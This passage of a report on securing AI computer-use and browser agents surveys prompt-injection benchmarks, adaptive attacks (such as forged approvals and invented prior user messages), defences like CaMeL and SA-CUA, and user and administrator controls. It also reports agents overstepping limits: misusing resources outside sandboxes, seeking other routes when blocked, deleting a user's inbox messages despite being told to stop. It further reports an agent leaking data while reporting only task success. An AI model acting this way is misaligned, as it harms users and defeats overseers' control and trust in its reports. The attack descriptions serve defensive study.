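| Same benchmark | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Fixed attacks | Whatever the public interface includes | 3.1% after 1 attempt, 20.0% after 15 |
| Same benchmark | Meta's Muse Spark | Fixed attacks | Whatever the public interface includes | 16.5% after 15 attempts |
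| Browser use (The Decoder) | Claude Opus 5 | Adaptive, many attempts per scenario | Probably on | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| Screen control, ten hard attacks (Seip and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | Fixed attacks | On | 0 of 10 |
| Same attacks | Claude Sonnet 5 | Fixed attacks | On | 2 of 10 |
| Screen control, research harness (Seip and colleagues) | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | Fixed attacks, one run per task | No added defence | 7.1% to 38.5%, depending on the set of tasks |

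Results from different tests in this table should not be ranked against each other. Comparing results within the Gray Swan benchmark is reasonable, although Anthropic ran it for the launch of its own model. Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards and tested the other developers' models through public interfaces that may include them. Any such safeguards should have helped its competitors. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the targets in the competition that supplied the attacks, so Anthropic does not treat Gemini's result as directly comparable.

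No attack succeeded in the 129 browser-use scenarios, which is impressive but doesn't show that the problem is solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real browsing, that result would be statistically compatible with about 2.3% of situations being vulnerable, and they were designed rather than randomly sampled. Anthropic had also previously offered outsiders rewards for attacking its latest model, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when the card came out.

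Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But the model also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested in agent settings, so resisting injected instructions and refusing harmful users do not necessarily improve together. Anthropic has since released more models, including two in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

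### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about a 63% chance in 100. To keep the chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the vendor would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Attackers can make many attempts with little effort, because text planted once on a public page creates a new attempt each time an agent reads it.

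Real attempts are not independent, however, and in Anthropic's own results repeated attacks succeeded less often than independence would predict. If every attempt in the coding test had had the same independent 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario should have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 13. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the same assumption would turn GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% single-attempt rate into about 38% after 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

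The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one scenario in ten has a 10% chance of failing at each attempt and the other nine never fail. The average is still 1% per attempt, as before. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken the weak scenario and none of the others, so about 10% of scenarios have failed, compared with 63% if each had a 1% chance per attempt. Most users therefore face less risk than the average and those with the weak setup face much more, but users can't tell from the average which setup is weak.

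Screen control once showed this pattern at much higher rates. Superalign, an unofficial site that relays Anthropic's figures, reports success rates of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200 for an earlier model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6. With safeguards on, it reports 57.1% after 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded.

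Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the tenth attempt may be much better than the first. Attempts against different users are also dependent, because many users run the same model behind the same safeguards, and a text that works on one may work on thousands. But repeated attempts make detection more likely, and an outsider usually doesn't know the target's exact setup. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive for this reason.

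The formula is therefore useful for showing why a 1% rate should not reassure customers, but it is a poor forecast. Customers comparing products would learn more from the number of scenarios an adaptive attacker broke after many attempts.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

All of these defences let the model read hostile text and then try to limit its influence. CaMeL, a design first published in 2025 for agents that use connectors and similar tools, separates planning from reading. One model, the planner, receives only the user's request and writes the complete plan. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted content but cannot call tools or change the plan.

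This is awkward for a computer-use agent, which normally looks at the screen to decide what to do next. Foerster and colleagues addressed this by having the planner anticipate what might appear on the screen. The planner writes a short program with many branches, and the quarantined model only answers the questions in that program.

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a museum's opening hours from its website into a document. Before the agent opens anything, the planner writes the steps: go to the site, check whether a cookie banner is visible, close it if so, find the opening hours, open the document, type them in and save. An ordinary program then carries out the steps. To check for the banner, the program has the quarantined model examine the screenshot and return a yes or no. To click a button, it gets the button's position from the same model. The planner never receives these answers.

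Suppose the museum's page contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's email. The quarantined model may read that text and even be misled by it, but the plan has no step that opens the mailbox, and nothing the quarantined model returns can add one. Foerster and colleagues call this control flow integrity. Only the planner determines which actions can run, in what order and under which conditions, so the guarantee holds however persuasive the injected text is.

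It covers the structure of the plan but not the information that passes through it. An advertiser could draw a fake cookie banner in an ad, and the quarantined model would then report the position of the wrong button. The program would click it because the plan says to close the banner, and the browser would go to the advertiser's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, since the attacker steers the agent down a path the planner already wrote. Cookie banners suit the attacker because almost every browsing plan must handle them. A plan to transfer money would be harder to exploit because the attacker would have to predict more specific steps and often falsify several answers in a row.

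They tried two checks against such deception. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and the other used a second model to check the first model's answer. Their attacks still got through in some cases. The original CaMeL also had rules about what data each tool could receive. These work well for a tool with a clear meaning, such as "send email", but are hard to write for a click.

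The design greatly reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. Foerster and colleagues tested it on OSWorld, a standard set of desktop and browser tasks, and report that it retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. The protected agent solved 62 of them within five attempts, a count that assumes somebody could pick out the successful attempt. It solved 31 (28%) on the first attempt, which seems the more realistic figure because users normally get only one.

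Most of the difficulty comes from planning for a screen nobody has looked at yet. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in a benchmark where agents work through ordinary tools, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. Stronger planners produced better plans, so the loss may shrink as models improve. The approach will still fail for some tasks, such as "do what my colleague's email asks", because nobody can write the steps before reading the email.

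### Hiding what strangers wrote

Seip and colleagues published a different compromise in October 2026. Their agent, SA-CUA, also has a planner and a quarantined model, but its planner sees the screen at every step, with all untrusted content blacked out. The planner can therefore respond to what happens without reading that content.

The agent hides all page content from its planner by default and reveals only the parts it has reason to trust. It relies on the accessibility tree, the structured description of an interface that screen readers use. For each type of page, a model proposes rules about which parts only the site's operator can write, working mainly from the page's structure with the text removed. These rules can reveal menus and headings while keeping posts, comments and messages hidden. If the rules miss something harmless, the planner has less information, but the omission does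 not expose it to an attack. The agent also blocks clicks and typing in hidden areas.

Many tasks need a fact from a hidden area, which the agent obtains through a procedure called endorsement. Suppose a user asks the agent to install a software package that prints coloured text, and a forum post names one. The quarantined model extracts the name, but the planner receives only a sealed placeholder. Another component, which never sees the name, works out from trusted sources what a suitable package would be called. An ordinary program compares the two names and releases the extracted one to the planner only if they match. An attacker can make the comparison fail but cannot argue for a different package.

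Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA on 185 tasks with injected attacks, using two planner models, and no attack succeeded. Their version of the CaMeL design for computer use also stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the same planner models and no protection, the attack success rate reached 46.2% in one group of tasks. In that group, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B as planner, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of the users' tasks, the CaMeL version 18.5% and the unprotected agent 95.4%.

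SA-CUA lost more performance on tasks without attacks. It completed 31% or 39% of a small selection of OSWorld tasks, depending on the planner, compared with 58% for the unprotected agent. On another set of 99 harmless tasks, it completed about half, compared with more than 90% for the unprotected agent. The CaMeL version completed 8% of the same OSWorld selection. That low score may partly reflect researchers tuning a rival's system less carefully than their own, but the first-attempt results from Foerster and colleagues were also low.

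The zero result depends on the labelling. On 160 screens that people had labelled by hand, the rules never exposed free text that a stranger could have written, though they also hid well over half of the trusted content. The screens came from a sample of sites and applications, so the rules could still expose such text on a site with an unusual layout. The attacks also came from fixed sets of tasks, and an attacker who studied the masking rules might do better.

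Seip and colleagues assume that the user has listed trusted sites and contacts, and that nobody has broken into those sites. They also treat the code-sharing site GitHub as a reference source for some values, although strangers publish there too. The agent protects only the integrity of its actions, so it could still disclose confidential information by itself, for example in a public post.

### Can anyone solve prompt injection completely?

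In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that developers have defined the problem too narrowly. Most defences look for instructions hidden in data. But an email might ask for a travel refund and add that the head of department has approved it. This email contains no suspicious command, and the agent should act on it only if the approval is real. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore genuine approvals.

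Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy in which the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. Applying it to an agent means asking who made a request, who receives the result, whose data is involved, what kind of action it is and what authorizes it. An attacker can supply a false answer to any of these questions.

The formal argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent, one where the approval is genuine and the agent should act, and one where an attacker has forged it and the agent should not. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, q. It wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − q and wrongly obeys the forged one with probability q, so the two error rates always add up to 1. However well it is trained, an agent that acts on 95% of genuine approvals will also act on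 95% of the forgeries it cannot tell apart from them.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their conclusion is conditional. They do not prove that such pairs of situations will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. If the agent can look up the approval in a finance system, it can tell the two situations apart, and the argument no longer applies to them. The title is best read as a claim that an agent with a wide range of work will always encounter some statements it cannot check, which is plausible but unproven.

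The main experiment used 4,200 pairs of emails to an assistant that could send replies. The emails in each pair differed by one clause. One claimed that the organisation had already authorised the assistant to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. In half the tests, the user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing.

Two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and its successor, had to tell the versions apart using only the emails. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. This shows that a scanner given only the email cannot determine whether the email's claim of authority is acceptable. The scores are weaker evidence about the quality of scanners in general, because the emails contained none of the typical wording these detectors look for and did not show what the user had permitted.

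The results for trained models are more worrying. When the user wanted only a summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 model replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority and 50% of those that did not, so the false claim made little difference. The main problem was that the model went beyond the user's request. A version with SecAlign training replied even more often, to 88% and 85% respectively. In a separate test with 4,300 conventional injections, neither model sent anything, but when asked to flag the attacks, the SecAlign version reported only 55% of them, compared with 90% for the original. Training against one kind of attack can evidently leave a model no better, or even worse, at related judgements.

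In an adaptive attack, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to another copy, which was working as the assistant, and revise them after each failure. The attacking copy knew the assistant's standing instructions and had up to 45 attempts per scenario. The assistant had made the mistake in 0.67% of cases with the original emails, but made it in 96.7% with the revised ones. The successful emails also worked unchanged on other developers' models, in 63% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 93% for Gemini 3 Pro.

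These models are older than Opus 5, so the results are weak evidence about the newest products. The gap between 0.67% and 96.7% still shows how misleading a test with fixed attacks can be. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user. The impossibility argument is weakest for this trick, because a mail system can check whether the user sent such a message. The model was vulnerable partly because nobody had given it a way to make that check.

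SA-CUA illustrates the trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe, because its zero attack rate comes with lost tasks. Endorsement is a form of verification that lets the agent act on claims a trusted source can confirm. Where no such source exists, the agent refuses and the user's task fails. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets a certain condition when the only information about that condition is the seller's description.

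### The risk that remains with customers

The main remaining risk is that the agent uses its existing access to act on plausible but false information in content it has to use. For example, a forged email might give a new bank account for a supplier. Even with training and scanning, the customer still needs to check that the change is real.

Customers also have to plan for agents that exceed their limits even when no attacker is involved. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Anthropic gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Claude Mythos 5 misused resources outside the permitted environment in 25.8% of scenarios, while newer models, including the Claude 5.5 series, did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. The models ran without the protections of the finished products, so these are not rates for everyday use.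 According to Exame, Anthropic states in its documentation for managed agents that the model's behaviour is not a security control and that an agent may look for another route when blocked.

Clear instructions are an easy way to make an assistant less likely to act without approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested 100 email threads that mixed a request the assistant could carry out with one that needed the user's approval. GPT-5.4 carried out the second request without approval in 34% of cases, and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user stated that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2. An instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas an account without permission to message outsiders would have prevented both models from sending those messages.

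## What users control: access, approvals and supervision

The user decides which accounts and files the agent can reach, how to word the task, when the agent must ask for approval, and whether to watch it work. Much of this happens before the agent starts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. They found that developers set limits and planned the work with the agent, as well as watching it run and reviewing the result. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, listed similar practices after fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and concluded that each is necessary but has its own limits.

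### Choosing what the agent can reach

Anthropic sorts Claude's tools into those that read, such as opening an inbox or taking a screenshot, and those that write, such as deleting a file or clicking on the screen. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a successful prompt injection needs both kinds of tool. Because clicking counts as writing, an agent that operates a browser can always write, so in practice the user chooses what the agent reads and whose accounts its clicks affect.

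Claude Cowork can access only the folders the user connects, but it can read, change and permanently delete anything inside them. Anthropic suggests connecting a dedicated working folder instead of a whole documents folder, and backing up anything important. Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers, so the files Claude opens are processed there.

In a browser, a separate profile is the equivalent of a working folder, with its own cookies and saved sign-ins. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. This limits both what the agent can do and what it sees, since its screenshots capture everything visible in a tab it is working in.

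Staying signed out altogether is stricter but often practical, since an agent can compare prices or read timetables without an account. An attacker who hijacks the agent then has no signed-in session to exploit. ChatGPT agent, which works in a browser on OpenAI's machines, can do many tasks this way. But signing out of websites does not disconnect email or file storage that a user has linked as an app, so OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* advises enabling only the apps a task needs. It also advises clearing the remote browser's data after a sensitive session.

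For desktop control, Claude asks for access to each application separately before using it. Anthropic blocks some applications by default, including trading and cryptocurrency apps. Users can add others to a blocklist, and Claude's requests to use those apps are then refused automatically. It makes sense to fill in this list before starting a task, because a user in the middle of one may approve a request without thinking. Anthropic's suggestions for the list include banking, healthcare portals and dating apps.

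Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in the browser or on the desktop for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or other people's personal information. In the browser, it also advises against using Claude for work accounts with sensitive company data. OpenAI only asks users to consider how sensitive a site's data is before they sign in. Taken literally, Anthropic's advice rules out much of the office work that people buy such agents for, since almost any inbox contains other people's personal information. Users will probably ignore the advice for email, where following it would mean not using the agent at all, but it is easy to follow for a bank account.

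### Wording the request

OpenAI gives "Check my email and handle everything" as an example of a request to avoid. This wording lets the agent decide what handling an email involves, and makes almost any instruction in a message look like part of the task. "List this week's unread messages that ask me a question, and do not reply to any" leaves much less room for interpretation.

A vague request can mislead the agent, and it can also make a classifier that reviews the agent's actions less reliable, because the classifier has to judge what the user authorised. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from Anthropic's coding product. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and Claude prepared to delete them from the shared server. The user had not clearly asked for this and may have meant only the copies on their own computer, so the classifier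 is designed to block such a deletion. In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier wrongly allowed a dangerous action, it had identified the danger but accepted a vague remark from the user as consent.

Instructions alone do not reliably restrain an agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Careful wording still matters when access is firmly limited. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but still did more than anyone had asked.

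### Choosing an approval mode

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In "Manually approve", Claude pauses for the user's approval. In "Automatically approve", the action classifier checks actions instead, and when it blocks a step, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. In "Skip all approvals", Claude does not pause and nothing checks its actions automatically. ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation before high-impact actions, requires the user to supervise it on certain sites (OpenAI's "watch mode"), and lets the user take over the browser.

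| Setting | What happens | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, "Manually approve" | The user approves a plan or an action. | Claude carries out an approved plan without asking about every step. |
| Claude, "Automatically approve" | A classifier reviews actions before they run. | In Cowork, it skips connector tools set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks them as destructive. |
| Claude, "Skip all approvals" | Claude works without pausing. | Only a few fixed prompts and prohibitions remain. |
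| Claude on the desktop | The user approves each application. | Approval covers whatever the application can do. |
| ChatGPT agent, confirmation | The agent asks before a high-impact action. | An action that does not count as high-impact goes ahead. |
| ChatGPT agent, watch mode | The user must supervise on certain sites. | The user may not notice a problem. |
| ChatGPT agent, takeover | The user operates the browser, with no screenshots. | The agent gets the signed-in session back afterwards. |

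Under manual approval in Chrome, Claude first asks the user to approve a plan rather than every step. The plan names the sites it will visit and the approach it will take. Once the user approves, Claude works within the plan but still asks before sensitive steps, such as downloading a file, and before visiting any other site. A user who wants to judge each step has to choose "Allow this action" on the sites where Claude asks every time. Choosing "Always allow actions on this site" instead gives Claude standing permission there, although an administrator's blocklist overrides it.

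Nvidia's AI red team objects to standing permissions for the riskiest actions. Its *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends a fresh approval each time before an agent does anything that breaks its isolation, such as opening a network connection, and concludes that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." A user who has seen one harmless action on a site knows little about the next one. But asking every time produces more prompts, and people stop reading them.

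Anthropic's guide lists actions that Claude in Chrome may not take in any mode, even with the user's permission, including purchases, creating accounts and permanent deletions. In its safety advice for Cowork, however, Anthropic tells users to switch to manual approval before purchases and holds them responsible for any that Claude makes. A cautious user would treat the prohibition as an extra safeguard and not rely on it to stop a payment.

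Several of these protections don't apply to desktop control. Anthropic warns that Claude operates the screen without the permission checks that apply to other Cowork tools. Claude normally needs explicit permission to permanently delete a file and is restricted to connected folders, but neither limit covers desktop control. If a user connects one folder and also allows Claude to use the computer's file manager, Claude could open a different folder there and delete its contents without a deletion prompt. The user would have approved only the use of an application, which doesn't sound like permission to delete files.

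Users who never choose a mode will increasingly get automatic review. It is already the default in the Chrome side panel for Cowork. Anthropic announced in a 22 October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that automatic review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

### Watching, taking over and stopping

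Anthropic tells users to look for signs that the task is drifting, such as Claude opening files or sites they never mentioned, and to stop it at once if something feels wrong. It does not expect them to check every command. This is realistic, but it assumes that a user who is only half watching the screen will be able to see the problem.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested supervision with 22 people and OpenAI's Operator, the forerunner of ChatGPT agent. The pages contained 16 kinds of "dark pattern", designs that steer visitors into choices they may not want, such as a pre-ticked box consenting to advertising. Participants could watch, override and resume the agent. They fell for the manipulation less often when supervising in 14 of the 16 tasks.

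Participants often avoided traps without identifying them, though, because many stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Their attention also narrowed to whatever the agent was looking at. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. The difference is small, and so was the study, but participants' comments are consistent with it. One said the agent had clicked on a product for him and he "did not even see other ones". Thirteen people had to guess why the agent made its choices, and eight complained about switching between its written plan and its actions.

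In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites with 48 participants. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they did much less to help people correct such actions once they appeared on screen. Users therefore have reason to put effort into the plan, and to stop the agent early if it departs from the plan, before working out what went wrong.

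Users can take over for steps they would rather do themselves. ChatGPT agent pauses when a site requires a login, and OpenAI takes no screenshots while the user has control. Users can also take over to enter card numbers and other private details. Similarly, participants in the study by Tang and colleagues were happy to let the agent search and fill in forms, but wanted to make financial decisions and choose between products themselves.

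### Tasks that run with nobody watching

Both companies let users schedule tasks. ChatGPT agent can repeat a finished task daily, weekly or monthly, and Cowork's scheduled tasks run in the cloud even when the user's computer is off. The user then can't watch or take over, and an approval prompt is useful only if somebody will see it in time. According to preliminary documentation for Microsoft's Copilot Studio, its agent refers questions to a supervisor named in advance, but a home user has nobody to name.

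Safety therefore depends almost entirely on what the task can access and how its instructions are worded. Anthropic recommends starting with low-risk jobs such as summaries and not scheduling anything that opens sensitive files, sends messages, makes purchases or is hard to undo. It also advises users to review the results of each run and pause tasks they no longer need. A forgotten task keeps its access and continues to read whatever strangers send or publish.

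Reviewing the results means checking more than the agent's own summary. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), only one attack on the advanced models succeeded. The agent sent out the data the attacker wanted, then reported only that it had completed the user's task. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that an agent can leak data and still give a normal report. For a scheduled task with mail access, the user would do better to check the sent folder than to read the summary.

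### Do people notice when something is wrong?

Claude Code users approve almost all permission prompts. Anthropic first reported an acceptance rate of 93%, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence that users approve without checking, because most of the requests were probably harmless and a careful reader would have approved them too. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they evidently do push back when there is something substantial to judge.

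Users also changed their settings. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed entirely. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Frequent approval may therefore reflect tiredness or deadlines more than trust in the agent.

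To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

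These numbers come from the company that sells the automatic reviewer, and the testers were not protecting their own work. People whose own files were at risk might well read more carefully. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start. It is unclear whether the same decline would occur with web agents, where a prompt might show a recipient and an amount instead of a line of code.

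Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied people whose agent had already been hijacked. They recruited 303 participants online, most of them frequent users of AI, and gave each three realistic jobs from a set of nine. In one, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, the agent replied to an email with private information and deleted the evidence. Participants saw one of three warnings, and the researchers later asked whether they had noticed anything unusual:

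- with a single notice at the start, 8.6% answered yes or were unsure;
- with a reminder beside every reply, 20.0% did;
- with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious, 25.0% did.

Only 2.7% correctly described an attack. Before the study, about three-quarters had been confident that they could spot problems with AI.

Li and colleagues give the group sizes as about 100 people per warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the difference between the reminder and the alert deserves little weight. Some of the attacks were nearly invisible unless the user repeated the agent's work, which makes the low rates less surprising. The rates are just as much of a problem, though, since real attackers will presumably prefer invisible attacks. Technical specialists did slightly worse than other participants. The researchers suggest that the specialists judged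 the quality of the output and trusted the process behind it.

An agent can also make mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Many had run checks, but these were too general to expose the fault, and some participants misread evidence of it.

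Yan's study comes closest to everyday use. Its 113 American participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which seven went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group saw only the ten actions that a model flagged as doubtful. Those ten included all seven that went beyond the task, but this group blocked only 53.9% of the seven.

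Some approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. The study also used imaginary money and took participants only about 11 minutes. Even so, about a third of those who saw every action let the assistant read private messages unrelated to the day's tasks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study, examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that the user's review had played a part in 105. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. These reports can't show how often approval prevents harm, because nobody reports harm that was prevented.

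### Fewer prompts or automatic review

One response to approval fatigue is to ask less often and at better moments. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that too many requests can make an agent less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before a harmful one. The remaining prompts also have to be easy to answer. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the work but take little effort to check, and *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether the user could undo the action.

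Asking users for approval less often does not necessarily make them more careful. A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed decisions that "never" would have settled. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions put to them, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve each action individually. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts. Overall, the group with rules blocked about 40% of excessive actions, the lowest share of the three groups, yet felt no less in control. The reason is unclear, but they may have felt that the rules already protected them.

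A plan gives the user something worth reading, but the user approves it before the agent has seen the pages that may cause problems. A plan to "compare three hotels and hold the best one" can be sensible and still lead the agent to a site where the booking is non-refundable.

The other response is to have a model review commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the model's block rate stayed level however long the session lasted. The automatic reviewer stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had let through. Adding human review to automatic review would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943 of 1,053. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This comparison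 is weaker than the experiment because people who choose different modes may also do different work.

The reviewer performs much worse when the agent is merely overeager. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the reviewer missed 17%, or about nine. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic concludes that users who already check every action carefully may lose protection by switching to the reviewer, while those who skip all approvals gain a lot.

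How much automatic review helps against injected instructions depends on the model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to make 720 attack attempts against each of several models. For the newest Claude models, the success rate was only 0.09% without automatic review and zero with it, so review could make little difference. For GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding product, OpenAI's own automatic review lowered the rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

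An automatic reviewer can compare an action with the request, but it lacks the user's background knowledge, such as which Daniel they meant or that a supplier always sends invoices on the first of the month. These measurements don't capture that loss. When the reviewer passes a doubtful case to the user, the result depends on human judgement again, as the second group in Yan's study showed. Automatic review looks like the better choice for long runs of routine steps that nobody reads anyway. For actions involving money, messages sent in the user's name or important files, Anthropic still advises users to watch closely or return to manual approval, which works best if those are the only prompts they see.

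### Settings for three tasks

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching supervision to the impact of an action. Low-risk browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards, while transfers, deletions and messages to others need a preview or explicit approval. It also recommends reversible steps wherever possible, such as drafting a message instead of sending it.

**Gathering public prices.** The agent doesn't need an account, so the user can run it signed out, either in ChatGPT's remote browser with every app disabled or in an empty browser profile. The user should name the product, ask for a table with a link for each price, and tell the agent not to create accounts or fill in forms. Automatic review is enough, so the user doesn't need to watch. A hostile page can still supply a false price or push a sponsored product, so the user should open the links for the cheapest few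 offers before relying on them. This is the only one of the three tasks suitable for running on a schedule.

An employer's rules may forbid using an agent to sort a work inbox. If they allow it, a connector with its sending and deleting tools turned off, or set to require approval, is better than the signed-in browser or the desktop. The user could ask the agent to label this week's messages as urgent, routine or newsletters, and not to reply, archive or delete. Labels are easy to reverse, but archiving is riskier because a malicious message could cause the agent to archive a bank's security warning before the user sees it.

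The user might approve actions manually for the first few runs, then switch to automatic review once the labels look right. No write tool should be set to "Always allow", because Cowork's reviewer may then skip it. Users should start each run themselves and check the newsletter pile afterwards for anything misfiled. A nightly schedule would save perhaps a minute a day, but it would go against Anthropic's advice on sensitive data.

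**Paying a bill.** The agent should prepare the payment but let the user make it. It can read the bill from a working folder, list the payee, account number, amount and due date, and compare them with last month's bill. The user then opens the bank's site in a browser profile the agent cannot access and makes the payment. As with the forged supplier email, an approval prompt would not reveal a false account number, so the user has to confirm any new number through a phone number or website that did not come from the bill.

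A user can let ChatGPT agent go as far as the company's payment page, then take over, enter the card details without screenshots being taken, sign out and clear the browser's data. A standing order or direct debit can pay a monthly bill without an agent.

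## What administrators can set: availability, sites, applications and approval rules

An organisation's settings limit what users can do even if they have stopped reading prompts. An administrator can switch a feature off, restrict it to certain people, sites or applications, and decide which approvals users may save. Users can't override some of these settings, but others are only defaults, and an administrator who confuses the two may rely on a restriction that any employee can undo.

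### Turning a feature on or off

An on/off switch is the bluntest control and the easiest to check. Anthropic says that if an owner (its term for a customer's top administrator) turns off the browser built into Claude's desktop app, users can't open it and Claude can't use it. Only an owner can turn it back on.

An agent often has several routes to the same web page, and each route has its own switch, so a company that turns off the Claude in Chrome extension may still have the built-in browser running. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* lists separate switches for the Codex desktop app's browser pane, the agent's use of that browser, its use of Chrome through an extension, and its control of desktop applications. In Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents, Microsoft offers a switch for computer use in each environment (a separate workspace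 for agents and their data) and another that controls the Microsoft-hosted browser across all of a customer's environments.

Gemini works in Chrome only when both the Gemini app and Chrome's GeminiSettings policy are turned on. Turning off the app removes Gemini everywhere, while turning off the policy removes it only from the browser (Google, 2025).

OpenAI lets administrators stop Mac users from enabling "locked computer use", which presumably means that the agent can work while the screen is locked. The restriction does not affect users who had already enabled the feature.

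For most of 2026, organisations had no setting for Claude's control of the desktop because their plans did not include it. In mid-November, Anthropic still offered it only on the individual Pro, Max and Ultra plans. By 27 November, it was gradually reaching business customers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. On business plans, it works only in the new version that combines chat and Cowork, and only after an owner turns it on. Its earlier absence from these plans gave organisations limited protection, since an employee with a personal subscription could have used desktop control on a work machine with only the limits they set themselves.

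### Limiting a feature to roles or groups

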